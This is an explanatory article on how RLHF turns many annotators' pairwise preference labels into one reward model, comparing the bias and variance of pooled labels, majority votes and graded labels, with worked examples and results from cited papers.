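# Bias and variance in learning from aggregated pairwise preference data

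## How comparisons from many people become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers show paid annotators a prompt with two candidate responses and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual reason for using comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

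Annotators often disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Labelers who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed at nearly the same rate. A reward model gives each response only one score, so training has to merge the conflicting choices. The way it merges them affects how much the scores would change with a new sample of data (variance) and how far off they would remain no matter how much data was collected (bias).

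### From one choice to a fitted reward

Call a prompt with two responses a comparison, and one annotator's recorded judgement on it a label. Suppose an annotator reads responses A and B and picks A. To learn from that label, developers need an assumption that links choices to scores, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with scores he called "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write Δ for the reward difference, the score of A minus the score of B. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A as

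σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(-Δ)).

A reward difference Δ of 0 means A has a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Δ is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a person perceives each response's reward plus random noise from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the response with the larger total. The predictions depend only on differences, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of them, and comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward.

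The likelihood of a label is the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person actually made. Training minimises its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 if the annotator chose A and y = 0 if they chose B, the loss on one label is

−y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

If the current scores give a reward difference of Δ = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − y. Suppose ten people label the same comparison, and six choose A while four choose B. The slopes sum to zero when σ(Δ) equals 0.6, the share of votes for A, which puts Δ at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The divided vote therefore produces a modest reward difference, which may not match any annotator's own opinion.

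Few comparisons get ten labels, and most of those for InstructGPT got one because of cost. Some later datasets have more. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. If a comparison with a single label had its own free Δ, the best fit would push that Δ to infinity. Shared parameters normally prevent this. Developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. If they train only this new layer, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and Liu and colleagues point out that the fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features between the two responses. Because all comparisons share the same weights, the fit combines information from votes on similar comparisons.

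How the labels were collected also affects how much information they carry. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons from one person on one prompt. These comparisons were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Thirty-six of them carry much less information than 36 labels from separate people on separate prompts.

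Let p* be the population preference probability, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss brings σ(Δ) as close as possible to the preference probabilities in the data, weighted by how often each pair appears. With randomly drawn annotators and unlimited data, those probabilities are p*, and the fit recovers them exactly if some set of scores can reproduce them all. Sometimes no set can. For example, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every individual is consistent. Scores cannot represent such a cycle, so the fit is a compromise that still differs from p* however many labels are collected.

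The language model, or policy, is then trained to maximise the average fitted reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales. This can greatly enlarge small differences. At β = 0.1, the reward difference from a 60–40 vote multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts the same formula to write the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in Δ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits the policy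 without a separate reward model. Because it uses the same cross-entropy loss, the same questions about combining labels apply to it.

### Bias, variance and consistency

The simplest quantity to estimate from labels is p* for a single comparison, and the obvious estimate is the share of m annotators who chose A. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, derive its properties for annotators drawn independently at random. Averaged over repeated samples, the share equals p*, so its bias is zero. Its variance is p*(1 − p*)/m. If p* = 0.6, the variance is 0.24 with one label and 0.01 with 24 labels. The typical error is 10 percentage points with 24 labels and one point with 2,400. The share converges to p* as m grows, so it is a consistent estimator.

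If one label in ten comes from somebody who clicks the first response, here A, without reading, the expected share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, a bias of 0.04. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias. At 24 labels, the variance is 0.0096 and the squared bias is 0.0016, so the careless clicks add little to the error. At 2,400 labels, the variance falls to about 0.0001 but the squared bias is unchanged. Nearly all the remaining error then comes from bias, which more labels from the same source would not reduce.

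Bias and consistency are separate properties of an estimator. If the true share is 0.6, adding one imaginary vote to each side before computing the share pulls the estimate towards one half, giving an average of 0.583 with ten labels and 0.5998 with a thousand. This estimator is biased at every sample size but consistent, because it converges to the true share as the number of labels grows. Using only the first label is unbiased but not consistent, since collecting more labels doesn't improve the estimate. For large preference datasets, the bias that matters is mostly the kind that remains as data grows.

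The choice of annotators can also create such a bias. OpenAI selected its contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, and they were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The share of them who prefer A may estimate p* accurately for that pool but still be a biased estimate for the public.

### Two sources of variance in one label

The variance of 0.24 for a single label reflects both differences between people and the chance that one person answers the same question differently on another day. If each person has their own probability of choosing A, p* is the average of these probabilities over the population. The variance of one label from a random person is the average of each person's own label variance, plus the variance of the personal probabilities.

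If half the people prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average probability is 0.6. The variance of one person's choice is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the second, for an average of 0.15. Each person's probability is 0.3 from the mean, so the variance between people is 0.09. The total variance is 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24.

Asking the same person again averages away only the 0.15, and it does so only if the answers are independent given that person's probability (a person who remembers their first answer and repeats it adds nothing). With m labels spread evenly over k people, the variance of the share is 0.15/m + 0.09/k. Ten labels can therefore be worth very different amounts:

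| How ten labels come in | Inconsistency | Disagreement | Variance of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, once each | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| Five people, twice each | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| One person, ten times | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.105 |

With 40 people drawn at random, the estimate for this comparison would typically be off by almost 5 percentage points, even if each person answered it an unlimited number of times.

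Ordinary datasets don't show how much of the variance is disagreement between people and how much is inconsistency within each person. The 0.24 would be all inconsistency if everybody chose A with probability 0.6, and all disagreement if 60% of people always chose A and the rest always chose B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of single anonymous labels can tell these cases apart, because the labels look the same in both. Asking the same annotator the same question more than once can distinguish them. In the example, two different people give different answers 48% of the time, while one person asked twice does so 30% of the time. The gap of 18 points is twice the 0.09 due to disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a small calibration subset. They also note that repeats alone don't identify people who have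 no preference but are forced to choose. Detecting those people requires an option to abstain or declare a tie.

Few studies measure how inconsistent people are with their own earlier judgments, but those that do suggest the inconsistency is large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. This figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is tiny, and some of the other 32% may be changes to "about the same", which the form also allowed, rather than reversals. The 68% is also not directly comparable with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, who did a different task. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may come from each person's own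 inconsistency.

That part can be treated as harmless noise only if it is random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that it is. They accept that somebody who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But answers can also depend on the wording or the order of presentation, or come from people who have no view and answer anyway. In two datasets of human feedback, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts came from ratings, not pairwise choices, and removing annotators also changes whose values remain in the data, so the figure does not isolate the effect of noise. Still, the findings make it hard to assume that a person's errors cancel out. If a habit such as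 favouring the first response shifts a person's probability of choosing A, asking more questions in the same format only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted probability.

### Two targets

So far the target has been p*, the chance that a random person prefers A. Another possible target is the average reward, which is the mean of people's individual rewards for a response. Halpern and colleagues treat it as the standard utilitarian goal. The two targets imply the same Δ if everyone has the same rewards, but generally imply different values of Δ when people's rewards differ.

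In the same population, half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their personal reward differences are log 9, about 2.20, and log(3/7), about −0.85, which average 0.67. Training on pooled labels, without regard to who gave them, instead leads to the Δ that matches p* = 0.6, which is 0.41. The results differ because σ is curved, so averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging rewards. With enough labels, the estimate of 0.41 becomes arbitrarily precise and correctly predicts how a random person would vote, but it is still 0.27 below the average reward difference.

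Choosing between the targets is partly a matter of values. p* weights each person's chance of voting for A equally, whereas the average reward gives more weight to people with strong preferences. The average reward also requires a common scale for strength, which the Bradley-Terry model bases on consistency. The first group counts for more here because its members waver less, but they might care more or just read more carefully. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference inside σ by a separate reliability parameter for each annotator. Under such a model, a probability of 0.9 can mean a modest preference held by an attentive person. Anyone claiming that a way of combining labels is unbiased therefore needs to name the target and, if it is the average reward, explain how different people's rewards are put on one scale.

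## Keeping every label or taking the majority vote

Suppose five annotators judge a comparison and four of them choose A. A developer can train on all five labels or reduce them to a single majority-vote label. *Diverging Preferences* describes majority voting as standard practice for reward models. It is appealing as a way to clean data, since one careless click seldom changes the outcome. But if the target is p*, the dissenting label is informative, because a 4–1 split suggests a smaller reward difference than a 5–0 split.

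### A model with several labels per item

In *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, analysis revised October 2026), Cheng, Asi and Duchi worked out the drawbacks of each choice in a simple statistical model. The model covers any task with two possible labels, such as deciding which of two bird species a photograph shows. Each of the n items has a vector of features x, and m people label every item independently. In the basic version, each person gives the first label with probability σ(θ·x), where θ is a vector of weights shared by all the labelers.

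For a comparison, x is the difference in features between the two responses and θ·x is the reward difference Δ, which makes this the familiar Bradley-Terry fit of a reward model's last layer. Because everybody shares θ, annotators disagree only by chance and not because they want different things. (Pooling people with different rewards creates a separate bias, which a later section covers.)

Cheng and colleagues compare a logistic regression on all nm labels with one on the n majority-vote labels, where coin flips settle ties. They examine the direction and length of the estimated θ separately. The direction determines which response in a pair gets the higher score. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, an estimate that is 10 degrees off misranks about 5.6% of pairs. The length determines how large the reward differences are, and therefore how confident the predictions are.

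### Why majority votes inflate confidence

A majority is more predictable than a single person. If p* = 0.7, one random annotator prefers A with probability 0.7, but at least three out of five do so with probability 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837. Logistic regression treats each majority-vote label as if it were one person's choice. It therefore fits a probability of 0.837, and the reward difference rises from 0.85 to 1.64.

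| Labels on the comparison | Chance that the majority prefers A | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 1.64 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 4.03 |

This error is a bias. More comparisons with five labels each only make the estimate settle more firmly on 1.64, and more labels on each comparison push it further from 0.85. (Going from three labels to four changes nothing. With coin flips for ties, four voters produce a majority for A with exactly the same probability as three.)

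Cheng and colleagues prove that the length of the fitted θ grows in proportion to √m. The share of votes for A has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5/√m, and the majority's reliability depends on how many of these standard deviations separate p* from one half, a number that grows as √m. If the features are Gaussian and the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, solving their equation for the length gives an inflation factor of about 1.5 with three labels and 2.0 with five. For large m, the factor approaches 0.91√m.

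Policy training magnifies the inflation. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800 when the reward difference is 0.85, and by about 13 million when it is 1.64. But doubling every reward difference has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a developer who tunes β by looking at the policy's outputs can undo inflation that scales every difference by the same factor, without knowing its cause.

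The stretch isn't quite uniform. With five labels, majority voting multiplies Δ by 1.88 when p* = 0.55 and by 2.16 when p* = 0.9. The number of labels can also vary between comparisons, as it does in HelpSteer2. Two comparisons with the same p* of 0.7 would then get target reward differences of 1.29 and 1.64 if one had three labels and the other had five, and no choice of β would correct that mismatch.

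Somebody who knows m could try to estimate the original Δ by replacing σ in the likelihood with the formula for a majority of m votes. This works only if σ describes individual choices. Cheng and colleagues prove that majority votes alone cannot show whether it does, because for any other length of θ and any other number of labelers, some other curve relating rewards to choices would produce exactly the same data. Even with the right formula, the length becomes harder to estimate as m grows, and with Gaussian features the variance of the best possible estimate rises as √m. For example, a vote among a thousand people would almost always favour A whether p* was 0.6 or 0.95, so the majority label barely helps to distinguish the two.

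### How fast the ranking improves

Both methods estimate the direction of θ more accurately with more labels. With all labels, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/(nm), because each label is a separate piece of evidence about θ. Quadrupling the labels per item therefore cuts the variance to a quarter. With majority votes, the variance falls only as 1/(n√m), so the same increase cuts it in half.

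Majority voting discards the size of the majority, so a 13–12 vote and a 25–0 vote produce the same label. A label gives information about θ only if its outcome was uncertain beforehand. One person's choice is uncertain over a wide range of reward differences Δ, but the majority of m people is uncertain only when Δ is within roughly 1/√m of zero, which is true of a share of items proportional to 1/√m. On those close items, the probability of the majority label changes about √m times as steeply with Δ as the probability of one person's label. Information depends on the square of that steepness, so each close item yields information of order m. Averaged over all items, majority voting therefore yields information of order √m per item, whereas keeping every label yields order m.

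Cheng and colleagues derive a lower bound showing that no estimator using only majority-vote labels can improve on the 1/√m rate as m grows.

The rate depends on how many items are close calls. Suppose the share of items with a p* within ε of one half is proportional to ε^κ for small ε. The variance of the majority-vote fit is then proportional to m^(−(2 − κ)/2). Gaussian features correspond to κ = 1 and give the 1/√m above. If close calls are much more common, κ is near zero and majority votes work almost as well as the full set of labels. If close calls are rare, with κ above 2, additional labels make the majority-vote fit worse, because nearly every majority label then agrees with some linear rule, many different rules separate the data perfectly, and logistic regression becomes unstable. Two responses from the same model will often be close in quality, so preference data probably favour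 majority voting more than easy image classification does.

### When the choice model is wrong

These rates assume that σ is the right link function, the curve that maps reward differences to choice probabilities. That assumption may be wrong even if all annotators share the same θ. Suppose half the annotators are careful and choose A with probability σ(2Δ), while the other half are careless and choose it with probability σ(Δ/2). On average, they choose A with probability 0.75 when Δ = 1 and 0.91 when Δ = 3. To match these probabilities, a logistic curve would have to multiply Δ by 1.11 when Δ = 1 and by 0.76 when Δ = 3, so no single multiplier fits both.

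In this situation, adding labels to the same items eventually stops helping the fit that uses them all. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance of its direction is proportional to

(L + V/m)/n.

V is the average variance of one label given the item, and L is the average squared gap between the fitted probability and the true average probability for an item. More labels on an item average away the randomness in its votes and estimate its vote share more precisely, but the logistic curve cannot match that share. These mismatches shift θ in different directions on different items. They cancel over the whole population but not exactly in a sample of n items, and only more items reduce the remaining error. Under the paper's assumptions, the wrong link therefore adds variance but not bias to the direction of θ, although the length of θ converges to a wrong value.

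Majority votes keep their slower gain even when the link is poorly chosen. Only items with Δ near zero still contribute noise, and there any smooth link is close to a straight line through one half, so its slope affects the result but its shape further out hardly does. For all other items the majority is almost certain, and the inflated fit also predicts near certainty. The bias in length that makes majority votes bad at estimating probabilities therefore also protects the ranking from a poor choice of link. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this robustness may justify cleaning labels aggressively when nobody can model the labeling process well.

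The size of L determines how many labels per comparison it takes before the limit on pooled labels matters. For the careful and careless annotators above, with reward differences that follow a standard normal distribution, L is about 0.0003 and V is about 0.19, so the two terms become equal only at about 600 labels per comparison. A worse mismatch would lower that number, but with three to five labels per comparison, the limit is unlikely to be a good reason to discard votes.

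Another remedy is to estimate the link, the curve that relates scores to choices, from the data. A developer can fit a rough direction, estimate the link, and then refit θ on all the labels using the estimated link. Cheng and colleagues show that this restores the 1/m rate if the estimated link converges to the true one. The same approach works with a separate link for each labeler when there is enough information to estimate each one.

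The proofs for both methods assume that the features split into a part along θ and an independent remainder. Gaussian features satisfy this assumption, but a language model's internal representation of text may not. Majority voting also requires the more probable label on each item to be correct. If annotators share a bias, such as preferring longer answers, that is strong enough to make the wrong label more probable, adding annotators makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

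### Evidence from images and reward models

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images. One dataset contains photographs of two similar blue birds, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak. Each photograph has 39 labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took features from a pretrained image network, compressed them to 25 numbers, and fitted both regressions with between 1 and 35 labelers, repeating the procedure 100 times. Accuracy improved with more labelers under both methods. Keeping every label gave significantly better accuracy than taking the majority vote, and predictions closer to the labelers' actual vote shares.

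They then tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. The two methods hardly differed on the full set, because the labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images and a unanimous vote gives both regressions the same information. They therefore restricted the test to 441 images on which at most 90% of labelers agreed. With up to 45 labelers, the majority-vote fit again improved less than the fit to all labels.

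A third experiment used a neural network to generate labels for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, simulating labelers of adjustable skill. Keeping all labels again beat taking the majority vote. It also beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD, two established methods that estimate how reliable each labeler is and then infer the most likely answer. The simulated labelers followed exactly the model that the regression assumed. This favours keeping every label, so the experiments with real labelers are better evidence, although they concern pictures with a correct answer rather than opinions about text.

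*Diverging Preferences* compares reward models trained on majority votes with reward models trained on all labels, using language data. It tests the models, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 500 held-out comparisons from each of two datasets. For each comparison, the paper records the probability that the model assigned to whichever response it scored higher.

| Dataset and type of comparison | Trained on majority votes | Trained on all labels |
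|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MultiPref, most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, most annotators called it a tie | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on majority votes made the models more confident in all four cases, as the theory predicts. The added confidence may be justified on the comparisons without dissent, since everyone who had a preference agreed. The ties are better evidence of overconfidence, because the natural prediction for a tie is close to 0.5 and the models trained on all labels came nearer to it.

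Reward models trained on all the labels still predicted similar reward differences for comparisons that divided annotators and for those that did not. A loss that favors accurate probabilities helps only if the model can predict from the text which comparisons will divide annotators, and these models mostly could not.

### When there is a right answer

Singer, Arab and colleagues (October 2026) seem to find the opposite problem in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. They examined 39 datasets of human labels and concluded that majority vote is underconfident. They treated the vote share itself as a statement of confidence and checked it against a reference label taken as the truth, rather than training a model on the majority labels. If the vote share is well calibrated, an answer picked by 60% of annotators is correct 60% of the time.

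The majority answer is usually more likely to be correct than its share of the vote would indicate. Suppose five annotators vote independently, each is right with probability 0.7, and the two answers are equally likely to be correct before the vote. An answer that wins 3–2 has a vote share of 0.6 but is correct 70% of the time, and one that wins 4–1 has a share of 0.8 but is correct 93% of the time. Averaged over all possible votes, the winner's share is 0.75 and its probability of being correct is 0.837.

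The same 0.837 appeared in the earlier example, where it overestimated the probability that one random person chooses A. Here it is the correct probability that the majority is right. Training on majority votes looks overconfident to Cheng and colleagues because they measure predictions against individual labels, while vote shares look underconfident to Singer and colleagues because they measure them against the truth. In matters of taste, there may be no truth beyond people's preferences, in which case the vote share is an unbiased estimate of p*. When one solution to an arithmetic problem is correct and the other is not, a developer may care more about the probability that the majority is right.

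Singer and colleagues summarise miscalibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. For majority vote, the average gap was 12.0 percentage points. Dawid-Skene and GLAD had gaps of 13.6 and 13.7 points, but they were overconfident. Both assume that annotators err independently given the true answer, so errors that annotators share would make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. That may explain part of their overconfidence, though the study did not isolate the cause.

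Adding annotators doesn't fix the underconfidence of vote shares. If every annotator is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the correct answer's share approaches 0.7 as the crowd grows, while the chance that the majority is correct approaches 1. Singer and colleagues prove that vote shares become calibrated in large crowds only if annotators are almost always right on average. In the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item, the gap was still 12.3 points for majority vote, compared with 5.4 for Dawid-Skene.

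Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant chosen on examples with known answers, reduced the average gap for Dawid-Skene from 13.6 to 5.9 points, but for majority vote only from 12.0 to 10.6. Rescaling by a single constant is evidently not enough to turn vote shares into probabilities of being right.

The existence of a true label also changes the case for aggregation. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, assume that each labeler flips the true label with some fixed probability, and derive upper bounds on the resulting classifier's error. Majority voting lowers the share of wrong labels, which reduces one part of the bound, but keeping labels separate provides more data, which reduces another. Taking the majority of three labels lowers the probability of a wrong label from 0.2 to 0.104, but only from 0.45 to 0.425 when labels are noisier. Wei and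 colleagues conclude that separate labels are preferable when the noise is high or labelers are few.

Their condition compares worst-case limits that count every wrong label as harmful. It also becomes harder for separate labels to meet as the number of items grows, which would seem to favour majority votes for large datasets. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, however, random errors in individual labels don't change the direction of θ, and the length of θ has to reflect them. When the target is p*, the analysis by Cheng and colleagues is more relevant.

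### Spending a fixed number of labels

The comparison so far has held the items fixed and varied the number of labels on each. A developer planning a new dataset more often has money for a certain number of labels, N = nm, and must decide how to spread them. Substituting n = N/m into the variances gives the following, up to constants:

| How the developer uses N labels | Variance if the link is right | Variance if the link is wrong |
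|---|---|---|
| One label on each of N items | V/N | (V + L)/N |
| m labels on each of N/m items, all kept | V/N | (V + mL)/N |
| m labels on each of N/m items, majority vote | proportional to √m/N | proportional to √m/N |

If the link is right and the developer keeps every label, how labels are split between new items and repeats does not affect the ranking. For example, five labels on each of 12,000 comparisons are as good as one label on each of 60,000. If the link is wrong, repeats are worse than new items, because only new items average out the mismatch. Majority voting loses a factor of order √m whether or not the link is right.

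The hidden constants make the loss somewhat smaller than √m in practice. When features are Gaussian and true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, the variance formula of Cheng and colleagues gives a factor of about 1.5 for three labels and 1.75 for five, compared with √3 ≈ 1.73 and √5 ≈ 2.24. A developer who bought 60,000 labels and reduced them to 12,000 five-label majority votes would then rank responses about as precisely as with 34,000 single labels. The developer would also have to deal with the inflated scale, which doesn't arise with single labels.

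The same advice applies to some kinds of testing. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study how to decide which of two classifiers is more accurate when labels cost money and may be wrong. They prove that collecting one label for each data point works best, contrary to the common practice of collecting several and taking the majority vote.

This accounting includes only the cost of labeling a new item. That is roughly right when a developer can draw new prompts from user traffic and generate two more responses cheaply. It is less accurate when specialists have to write the prompts, or when only a few hundred suitable ones exist. Extra labels on the existing comparisons are then the only way to get more data, and the developer should normally keep them all.

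The theory also assumes many more items than adjustable weights. Cheng and colleagues warn that with very many features the data can become perfectly separable, in which case their formulas no longer apply. Retraining a whole language model as a reward model comes much closer to that situation than fitting only the last layer. Majority voting may make the problem worse by removing the contradictory labels that would otherwise keep a comparison's reward difference finite.

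Single labels cannot show how often two people disagree about a comparison, but labels from several people on a random subset can. A developer could collect five labels on each of 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons and one on each of 50,000 others, which would still total 60,000 labels. Training on every label would avoid the inflation from majority votes, and the developer could use the 2,000 comparisons to check whether the predicted probabilities match how people divide.

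## Why graded labels lower variance

A label that records only the winner leaves out how clear the win was, and many annotation forms record that too. Meta's Llama team had annotators mark the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the training of Llama 3 merged the top two grades and discarded comparisons with the other two. The paper shows how to keep all the grades by coding each as a number between 0 and 1. If the numbers are right on average, graded labels lead to the same reward model as winner-only labels, but with less noise.

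### Coding grades as numbers

Let 1 stand for a clear preference for response A, 0 for a clear preference for B and 0.5 for "same". "Slightly better" might get 0.75. The coded grade z takes the place of y in the cross-entropy loss, which simplifies to

log(1 + e^Δ) − zΔ.

A soft label is a training target such as 0.75, used in place of a win or a loss. The label z appears only in the loss term −zΔ, so the loss is linear in z, and its average over many annotators depends only on their average label. At Δ = 1, for example, the loss is 1.313 − z, which is 0.313 for a clear preference for A, 0.563 for "slightly better" and 0.813 for a tie.

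Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore need to assume only marginal unbiasedness, which means that for every comparison, the label averaged over randomly drawn annotators equals the population preference probability p*. The expected loss is then log(1 + e^Δ) − p*Δ for any number of grades, and it is lowest where σ(Δ) = p*. Binary, three-grade and five-grade labels would all produce the same reward model with unlimited data. The argument also applies to DPO.

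Liu, Pan and colleagues describe this assumption as no stricter than the usual one for binary labels. But on the scale {0, 1}, it holds by definition if annotators are a random sample, because p* is the chance that a random annotator picks A. With a third grade, it also depends on how people use "same". If 60% of annotators choose A, 20% choose B and 20% answer "same", the average label is 0.7. That equals p* only if the undecided 20% would split evenly when forced to choose.

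Liu, Pan and colleagues support the assumption that graded labels are unbiased by citing the "wisdom of the crowd" and Francis Galton's 1907 article about a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The analogy is loose, since an annotator who clicks "slightly better" may not be trying to guess a number. To fix this, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. How biased graded labels are depends on whether people can follow this instruction. In the rest of the argument for lower variance, they assume that the labels are unbiased.

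### How much the noise falls

Suppose p* = 0.8. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators instead have the scale {0, 0.5, 1} and use only the two grades nearest to 0.8, then 60% must answer 1 and 40% must answer 0.5 for the labels to average 0.8. The variance is then 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. On the scale {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1}, 80% answer 0.75 and 20% answer 1, and the variance falls to 0.01.

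| Scale | Labels given when p* = 0.8 | Variance of one label | Binary labels whose average has the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | 0 (20%), 1 (80%) | 0.16 | 1 |
| {0, 0.5, 1} | 0.5 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1} | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 | 16 |

If annotators use only two grades, a below p* and b above it, the variance is (b − p*)(p* − a), so the noise depends on how far apart the grades are.

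Annotators can be unbiased without using the nearest grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that every unbiased way of using a scale is a mixture of such two-grade patterns, each with one grade at or below p* and one at or above it. An annotator pool that uses only the two ends of a five-grade scale is still unbiased if 80% choose 1 and 20% choose 0, but its labels have a variance of 0.16, the same as binary labels. If half the pool does this and the other half uses the nearest grades, the variance is 0.085. Adding grades therefore lowers variance only if annotators use the grades between the two ends.

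### Turning fine labels into coarse ones

To compare two scales in general, Liu, Pan and colleagues define a relation they call hierarchical expectation. A finer label stands in this relation to a coarser one if, for each comparison, the coarse label averages to the fine label whenever the fine label is known:

E[coarse | fine] = fine.

It is enough that a developer could produce valid coarse labels from fine ones by adding random noise; nobody has to answer the same question on both scales. In the example with p* = 0.8, the developer could keep each 1 on the five-grade scale and flip a fair coin to replace each 0.75 with 0.5 or 1. The result is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, as on the three-grade scale. Replacing each 0.5 with 0 or 1 in the same way then gives the correct binary labels, 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8.

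Each conversion adds variance without changing the average. By the law of total variance, the variance of the coarse label is the variance of the fine label plus the average variance of the added noise. The first conversion raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.06, and the second raises it to 0.16.

You can turn any unbiased graded label z into a binary one by recording a win for A with probability z. This keeps the mean at p* and can't lower the variance, so binary labels have the highest variance of any unbiased labels. A label that always equals p* has no variance. A finer scale never has higher variance than a coarser one if it includes all the coarser scale's grades and annotators use only the nearest grades on either side of p*.

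Adding grades can increase noise if the longer scale leaves out a grade that the shorter one has. For example, the four-grade scale {0, 1/3, 2/3, 1} has no tie. On a comparison with p* = 0.5, annotators using it have to split between 1/3 and 2/3, which gives a variance of 0.028, whereas on {0, 0.5, 1} they can all answer "same" with no variance. At p* = 2/3, the four-grade scale has no variance and the three-grade scale has 0.056. A forced choice on a tied pair "adds unnecessary noise", according to the lay summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, and a longer scale without a tie reduces that noise but doesn't remove it.

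### The bound on overfitting

Less noise in the labels should leave the reward model less noise to fit. Liu, Pan and colleagues make this precise with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can match random noise. Give each of n comparisons a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then search the family for the reward model r whose losses line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

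R = E[ sup_r (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓᵢ(r, zᵢ) ].

Here ℓᵢ(r, zᵢ) is the loss of r on comparison i with label zᵢ, and sup (the supremum) is the largest value that any r in the family can reach or approach. The average is over the signs, the comparisons and the labels. By a standard argument, a reward model fitted by minimising the training loss has an expected loss that, averaged over datasets, is at most 2R above the lowest in the family. A smaller R therefore gives a tighter guarantee against overfitting.

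Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that R is no larger for the finer of two labels related by hierarchical expectation. They hold the comparisons and signs fixed and treat the supremum as a function S of the list of labels. Let f be a list of fine labels and c a list of coarse labels made from f, with separate coin flips for each comparison.

For any one reward model r, S(c) is at least as large as the sum that r achieves with the labels c, because S takes the best model for each list. Now average over all the coarse lists that could arise from f. The sum for r is linear in the labels, and each coarse label averages to the fine one, so r's sum averages to its value at f:

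E[S(c) | f] ≥ (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓᵢ(r, fᵢ).

The left side doesn't depend on r, so the inequality must also hold for the r that makes the right side as large as possible. That largest value is S(f), which gives

E[S(c) | f] ≥ S(f).

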